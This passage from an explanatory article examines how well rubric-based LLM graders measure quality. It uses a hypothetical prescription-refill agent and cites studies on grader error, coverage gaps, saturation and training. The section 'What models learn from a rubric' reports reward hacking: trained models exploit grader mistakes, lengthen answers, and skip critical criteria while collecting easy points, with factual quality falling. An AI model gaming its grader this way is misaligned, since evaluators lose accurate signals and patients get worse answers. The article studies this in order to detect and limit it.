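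Suppose the refill agent's grader marks 95% of met criteria as met, but also marks 20% of unmet ones as met. If it marks 65% of all the criteria as met, the corrected figure is (0.65 − 0.20)/(0.95 − 0.20), or 60%.

This correction applies to an average, not to the verdict on any one reply, and it assumes that the grader makes mistakes at the same rate for every agent. A grader that favors long answers will wrongly mark more criteria as met for an agent that writes long replies, so the experts' sample has to include replies from each agent being compared. The sample also needs many unmet criteria, because with only 100, an estimate of 20% for $b$ could easily be off by 8 points in either direction. The estimates of $a$ and $b$ hold only while the grader, its prompt and the criteria stay the same, so a team that changes any of them should regrade the same replies with the new version and recalculate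 both.

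## Do rubric scores cover what matters?

A grader that always agreed with experts would still produce misleading scores if the rubric tested the wrong things. The refill agent could score 95% while giving patients false information that no criterion mentions. It could also score well because the test included nobody with chest pain, or meet every criterion while its patients still ran out of tablets. Each of these three gaps needs its own test.

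| Gap | Example | How to measure it |
|---|---|---|
| An important quality has no criterion | Nothing checks the agent's advice about alcohol | Add a fault to a good answer and see whether the score falls |
| No test task triggers a criterion | The rubric covers chest pain, but no test patient has it | Count how often each criterion applies |
| A criterion is unrelated to real outcomes | Points for a greeting that has no effect on whether patients get their tablets | Compare scores on each criterion with outcomes recorded later |

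### Planting errors in good answers

Expert review of the written criteria is a poor test of whether any are missing. For *PRBench* (2025), a benchmark of professional reasoning, a second expert reviewed each rubric, and these reviewers agreed with 93.9% of the criteria overall. This is good evidence that the criteria are sound, but not that they are complete. Claw-Eval's audit of whether the items together cover the task and RIFT's check for missing criteria test for this more directly.

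In *When Rubrics Fail*, Farrow, Li and colleagues (2026) test coverage directly. They collected answers by OpenAI's o3 to questions from HealthBench, HealthBench Professional and a third medical benchmark. Another model, which did not see the rubric, then inserted one clinical error into each answer and left the rest unchanged. It chose from 13 kinds of error, such as a wrong dose, a missed contraindication or an invented study. The same grader scored the original and altered answers.

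The score often stayed the same. In one example, an answer with a hundredfold dosing error scored about as well as the safe original. Twelve clinical reviewers, including doctors, medical students and a pharmacist, checked 117 of the HealthBench pairs. In 80% of their reviews, they concluded that the error would change the diagnosis or treatment. Most of the errors therefore mattered, though some of the unchanged scores were probably fair.

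Rubrics caught errors best when a criterion stated the fact to check. They did worse on additions the rubric's writer could not have foreseen, such as an unsupported second diagnosis. In a separate experiment with 490 pairs of true and false answers, Farrow and colleagues removed the fact-checking criteria from detailed rubrics. On the hardest pairs, ties rose from 3.6% to 39%.

Adding criteria for known types of error helped, and so did separately checking each answer against medical sources. Both methods also flagged some of the original answers. The separate check seems more promising because nobody can list every false statement in advance. Missing requirements are easier to list, but not every suggested requirement belongs in the rubric. Tkachenko and colleagues have a model turn reported omissions into criteria, and they tell it to ignore omissions that matter only to one way of solving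 the task.

### Can a fixed rubric cover everything?

A theorem by Gupta, Shandilya and colleagues (2024), in *CARMO*, seems to rule out complete coverage. Let $c_1, \dots, c_n$ be any finite set of criteria, each of which gives every answer a number. With a constant $w_0$ and a weight $w_i$ for each criterion, the rubric's score is

$$T = w_0 + w_1 c_1 + \dots + w_n c_n$$

The theorem states that some true measure of quality has zero correlation with $T$, whatever the weights. An evaluator trying to predict that measure from the rubric could do no better than to ignore the criteria and give every answer the same average score.

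In the proof, each way of scoring answers is a point in a space with very many dimensions. The weighted sums of $n$ criteria and a constant span at most $n + 1$ dimensions, so some other way of scoring is at right angles to all these sums and therefore has zero correlation with every criterion. For example, suppose a question about a drug has four equally common replies.

| Reply | States the dose | Asks about kidney disease |
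|---|---|---|
| A | Yes | Yes |
| B | Yes | No |
| C | No | Yes |
| D | No | No |

A rubric might check only the dose when what matters is whether the reply asks about kidneys. If half of the replies that pass ask about kidneys, and so do half of those that fail, the score doesn't help identify the replies that ask.

However, in the theorem the objective is chosen after the criteria are fixed, and it can be absurd, such as whether the reply has an even number of words, whereas a clinic starts with an objective and writes criteria for it. In a small enough domain, a fixed rubric can track every possible objective. If A to D were the only replies, three criteria ("is it A?", "is it B?", "is it C?") could reproduce any scoring of them with suitable weights. Real conversations vary far too much for that, but the theorem doesn't imply that a careful rubric for refills must fail.

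Gupta and colleagues use the result to argue for criteria that a model generates for each query. The same construction also applies to those criteria, because an adaptive method still gives each answer one final number, and some objective is uncorrelated with that number. They conjecture informally that adaptive criteria avoid the problem, and they say the theorems do not refute fixed rubrics in practice. Chen and colleagues cite the work in their survey as showing that fixed rubrics struggle to approximate complex reward functions, which is more than the theorem proves.

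### JudgmentBench: rubrics against comparisons

Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *JudgmentBench*, tested how well rubrics track quality on 30 legal tasks, such as drafting a closing checklist or answering the arguments in a brief. The tasks came from a benchmark by the legal AI company Harvey, and legal experts had written and reviewed a rubric for each one. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote answers at three levels of quality, following prompts for excellent, good or intermediate work in six respects, including depth, precision and completeness.

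The researchers recruited 51 lawyers with a median of ten years' experience. On each task, a lawyer either scored three answers with the rubric or compared them in pairs. When the researchers pooled the lawyers' judgments, the comparisons had an average rank correlation of 0.91 with the intended order. The rubric scores averaged only 0.15, where random ordering would average 0. Comparisons were also faster, taking a median of 1.9 minutes each, against 4.7 for a rubric score.

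The 0.91 makes individual lawyers look more reliable than they were. They chose the better answer in only 67% of individual comparisons, but pooling many judgments gives nearly the right order. Pooling can't help a rubric whose average scores are in the wrong order. The table shows how often each method favored the better answer, with ties counting as half.

| Evaluator | Comparison | Rubric |
|---|---|---|
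| Lawyers | 66.9% | 54.2% |
| GPT-5.4 | 59.9% | 42.7% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 70.2% | 44.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 89.0% | 46.5% |

Length accounts for much of the lawyers' success. The better answer was longer in 99.3% of their comparisons. Yang and colleagues therefore had Claude rewrite weaker answers to be longer than the excellent ones, and 12 of the lawyers judged 300 of the new pairs. The excellent answer's win rate fell from 70.3% to 43.7%. If being longer helps the excellent answer as much as being shorter hurts it, length contributes (70.3 − 43.7)/2, or 13.3 points, and everything else contributes 7.0. About two-thirds of the lawyers' original 20.3-point advantage over chance is then associated with length.

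With length balanced, the lawyers would choose the excellent answer about 57% of the time, not far above the rubrics' 54%. The comparison is rough because the two figures come from different sets of answers and only the lawyers' figure is balanced for length. Some of the length effect may reflect real quality, since a memo that covers more exceptions is longer and often better. If the lawyers had always chosen the longer answer, they would have picked the excellent one 99% of the time, so they were not judging by length alone.

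The rubrics also separated the answers poorly. On individual criteria, an excellent and an intermediate answer received the same points 75% of the time. The excellent answer received more points 14% of the time and fewer 11% of the time. One model wrote all the answers, so they probably contained many of the same facts and differed more in how well they used them. Experienced lawyers may recognize a persuasive argument without being able to list in advance what makes it persuasive.

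Deductions were a large part of the problem for GPT-5.4. It gave excellent answers more positive points than intermediate ones but also deducted more from them. Without the deductions, its average scores ranked excellent answers above intermediate ones on 83% of tasks instead of 37%. Removing deductions made little difference for the lawyers.

*SoK* (2026), a review of methods for grading legal answers, objects that the test favored comparisons. The prompts raised or lowered all six qualities together, but real answers often differ in which issues they cover, and rubrics are good at detecting those differences. Nobody had validated these rubrics against graded answers either. Yang and colleagues partly address the first objection by testing answers that were strong in some respects and weak in others. Model graders still did better with comparisons, but no lawyers judged these answers. *SoK*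 also cites a case in which a model that used a rubric to compare exam answers did only as well as ordinary rubric grading.

The best argument for keeping the rubric is that developers can learn what to fix from a failed criterion, such as "States the filing deadline", but not from a comparison or an overall mark. It makes sense to use comparisons to choose between two versions and rubrics to diagnose each one. Comparisons can also improve the rubric, because when experts prefer the lower-scoring answer, their reason may be something the rubric leaves out.

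### Rare triggers need chosen tasks

The second gap is easier to calculate. Suppose 2% of a clinic's patients report chest pain, and the clinic tests its agent on 200 random requests. About four will involve chest pain. If the agent handles about half of these correctly, the standard error of its pass rate is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.5 \times 0.5}{4}} = 0.25$$

The true rate could be almost anything. The test also has about a 9% chance of including at most one such patient. If a trigger occurs in one request in a thousand, a random set of 200 requests has an 82% chance of containing no case.

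Reducing the standard error to 0.05 takes about 100 cases of chest pain, or 5,000 random requests. Choosing or writing 100 requests that involve chest pain takes much less work. The clinic should list its conditional criteria, decide how many cases each one needs, and select tasks until it has enough. A single task can count toward several criteria, such as when a patient with chest pain has also run out of refills. The set also needs harmless complaints that sound similar. Otherwise, an agent that sends every patient to the emergency room would pass.

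### Do higher scores mean better outcomes?

Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026) studied the third gap in *Criterion Validity of LLM-as-Judge for Business Outcomes in Conversational Commerce*, using conversations from a Chinese matchmaking platform that sells its services to parents seeking partners for their adult children. The outcome was again rare. Only 319 of 59,316 conversations (about 0.5%) had a verified purchase, so a random sample of 60 would probably have contained none. They instead sampled 25 conversations that led to a purchase and 35 that did not, all with human consultants. Claude Opus 4.6 scored each conversation from 1 to 5 on seven dimensions.

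| Dimension | Correlation with a purchase |
|---|---|
| Finding out what the parent needs | 0.368 |
| Pacing | 0.354 |
| Empathy | 0.178 |
| Accuracy about the product | 0.156 |
| Handling objections | 0.143 |
| Consistency with the brand | 0.138 |
| Remembering earlier messages | 0.018 |
| Weighted total | 0.272 |

Only the first two dimensions were statistically significant after correction for testing seven. The total correlated less strongly than either, apparently because it included dimensions that had little to do with sales. Giving pacing 40% of the weight and memory none raised the total's correlation to 0.351. The researchers had designed those weights using a pilot of 14 other conversations, so the test was partly independent.

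The evidence is thin. With 60 conversations, each correlation could easily be off by 0.2, and the researchers did not test whether the difference between the total and the best dimension could be due to chance. They also did not measure how keen each parent was to buy at the start, and keen parents could have made the consultant's pacing look better. Their pilot showed how such comparisons can mislead. Conversations without a sale had higher average scores, but humans made all three sales and none of the ten AI conversations led to one. The link between high scores and failure largely disappeared among human consultants alone.

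A sale is also the company's goal and not necessarily the parent's. Accurate prices would be worth requiring even if they reduced sales. Outcome data can help a team weight criteria meant to improve that outcome, but a weak correlation with the outcome is no reason to drop a criterion about honesty or safety. For the refill agent, a team would do better to record whether patients received the right tablets before running out.

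### When every answer scores well

Criteria stop separating good answers from better ones when nearly every answer meets them. This is called saturation, and it has already happened on HealthBench Consensus. Suppose several strong refill agents all meet the same 18 of 20 equally weighted criteria. Their scores lie between 0.90 and 1.00, and the other two criteria decide the ranking. One wrong verdict on either of those two moves an agent's score by 0.05, half of that range.

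A high score can also come from counting the same strength several times. Skalnes and colleagues edited HealthBench replies to change one criterion at a time. For 53% of the physicians' criteria that a reply already met, making the reply fail that criterion also made it fail another. For unmet criteria, making the reply pass one also made it pass another in only 29% of cases.

In training, saturation removes the learning signal altogether. A common method, GRPO, has the model write several answers to each task and reinforces those that score above the group's average. *Reward-Adaptive Co-Evolution of Policy and Rubric* (2026) points out that if all the answers get the same score, the model learns nothing from that task, however high the score is. The problem gets worse as the model improves while the rubric stays the same.

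*RuACT* (2026) proposes splitting a saturated criterion into finer ones. For example, "Explains how to monitor blood pressure" might become criteria for how often to measure it, which readings are too low and what to do about them. The method keeps up to three new criteria that some current answers meet and others fail. They share the original criterion's points, so the topic doesn't gain weight.

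This matters because, as *Chasing the Tail* (2025) argues, training results depend mainly on how accurately the reward ranks the best answers. In an evaluation, though, splitting criteria may only add details that experts disagree about. The original criterion should stay either way, because it will show if the agent's next version stops doing something basic.

### What models learn from a rubric

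Training exposes a rubric's gaps more than testing does, because training reinforces whatever earns points over thousands of attempts. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) separate failures caused by grader mistakes from those caused by omissions in the rubric. They trained the small model Qwen2.5-7B on medical and science questions, once with GPT-4o mini as the grader and once with the stronger GPT-OSS-120B. A panel of three leading models then regraded the answers on the same criteria.

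At regular intervals, the researchers looked at the criteria that the training grader had newly marked as met. When GPT-4o mini graded answers to medical questions, the whole panel rejected 39% of these verdicts early in training and 65% by the end. With the stronger grader, the figure stayed between 15% and 21%. The model trained with GPT-4o mini reached its best HealthBench score partway through training and then lost a quarter of its gain, while the model trained with the stronger grader kept improving. In about a third of the rejected verdicts, the grader had accepted an answer that met only one part of a compound criterion, which is a good reason to write criteria that each contain a single requirement.

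The stronger grader did not fix the omissions. Judges that used the rubric preferred the trained model's answers, but judges without it preferred the original model's. The trained model had improved on completeness and on criteria that require the answer to mention something, but it had become worse on factual correctness, conciseness, relevance and overall quality.

Every criterion in these rubrics carried positive points, so an irrelevant or false addition usually didn't lower the score. Penalties like HealthBench's would probably have limited the damage. The judges without a rubric were also models, so their preferences don't prove quality. But model judges often favor long answers, which makes their preference for the more concise original fairly convincing.

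A model can also learn to skip a difficult, critical criterion and make up the points on easy ones, as *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) explains. One way to prevent this is to group criteria and give points only if the answer meets every criterion in a group.

Longer answers tend to score higher even without training. In *An evidence-traceable benchmark of clinical reasoning in large language models*, researchers asked two models for concise, normal and detailed answers to the same 406 cases. DeepSeek-V4-Pro's median answer grew from about 500 to 1,900 characters, and both models' scores rose with length. *ResearchRubrics* (2025), which tests agents that write research reports, found correlations of about 0.20 to 0.28 between length and score for two of its three agents, and attributes them to longer reports covering more criteria. That helps readers who want everything covered, but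 a busy nurse may not want a longer answer. OpenAI's length adjustment reduces the incentive to write long answers, but developers can target the adjusted score too. *MDIA* (2026), for example, describes a diagnostic system whose designers told it to write shorter answers.

Training on a rubric doesn't always make answers longer. In the Health-SCORE experiments, Yang and colleagues found that answers averaged 683 tokens (words or parts of words) before training, 364 after training on their 29 shared criteria, and 425 after training on the physicians' own criteria instead. Both sets of criteria came from physicians and may have put more weight on concision than the model-written rubrics in the other study. The researchers warn that a short answer can still exploit the rubric, and recommend checking answers against separate human-written criteria.

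There is also good evidence that rubric training can produce real improvements. In the DRACO experiments, code that played no part in the reward confirmed that the trained model completed more tasks. Few medical tasks can be checked this way. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) describes a substitute in which a stronger model from another family regrades answers to unfamiliar tasks every 20 training steps. But if the second grader uses the same rubric, it can reveal only the first grader's mistakes. Finding what the rubric omits requires judges who work without it, preferably including some experts.

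Another approach is to change the rubric during training. *MetaRubric* (2026) revises criteria in response to the model's errors while keeping the original requirements. This could close gaps in the rubric as training exposes them, if something other than the rubric detects the errors.

### Does a more accurate grader train a better model?

The results with GPT-4o mini suggest that a poor grader does harm. But among reasonable ways of using the same grader, the most accurate isn't always the most useful for training. In *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) compared true-or-false verdicts on each criterion with ratings from 0 to 10. They trained two small models on medical and science questions and used a stronger model to score the results.

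Training with ratings gave a better average result than training with true-or-false verdicts in 10 of 16 comparisons. With GPT-OSS-20B as the grader, ratings did better in seven of eight, even though they matched the majority verdict of three stronger models less often than true-or-false verdicts did. Ratings probably did better because they produce fewer ties. If eight answers all meet a criterion, true-or-false verdicts score them the same, while ratings can favor the one that meets it best. The gains were small. On HealthBench, for example, one model scored 0.269 after training with ratings and 0.261 with true-or-false verdicts.

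In another test, more accurate grading mostly coincided with better training results. Asking the grader for its verdict before its explanation gave the best training result in 12 of 16 settings and the most accurate verdicts in 5 of 8. The researchers suggest that when a weak grader explains first, a mistaken explanation can lead it to the wrong verdict.

These results are a reason to choose a grading format based on how the grades will be used. A team training a model may accept slightly less accurate ratings because they distinguish between more answers, while a team deciding whether an agent is safe to release needs accurate verdicts. Zhang and colleagues measured usefulness by the trained models' rubric scores, so their study can't show whether either format led to answers that helped patients more.
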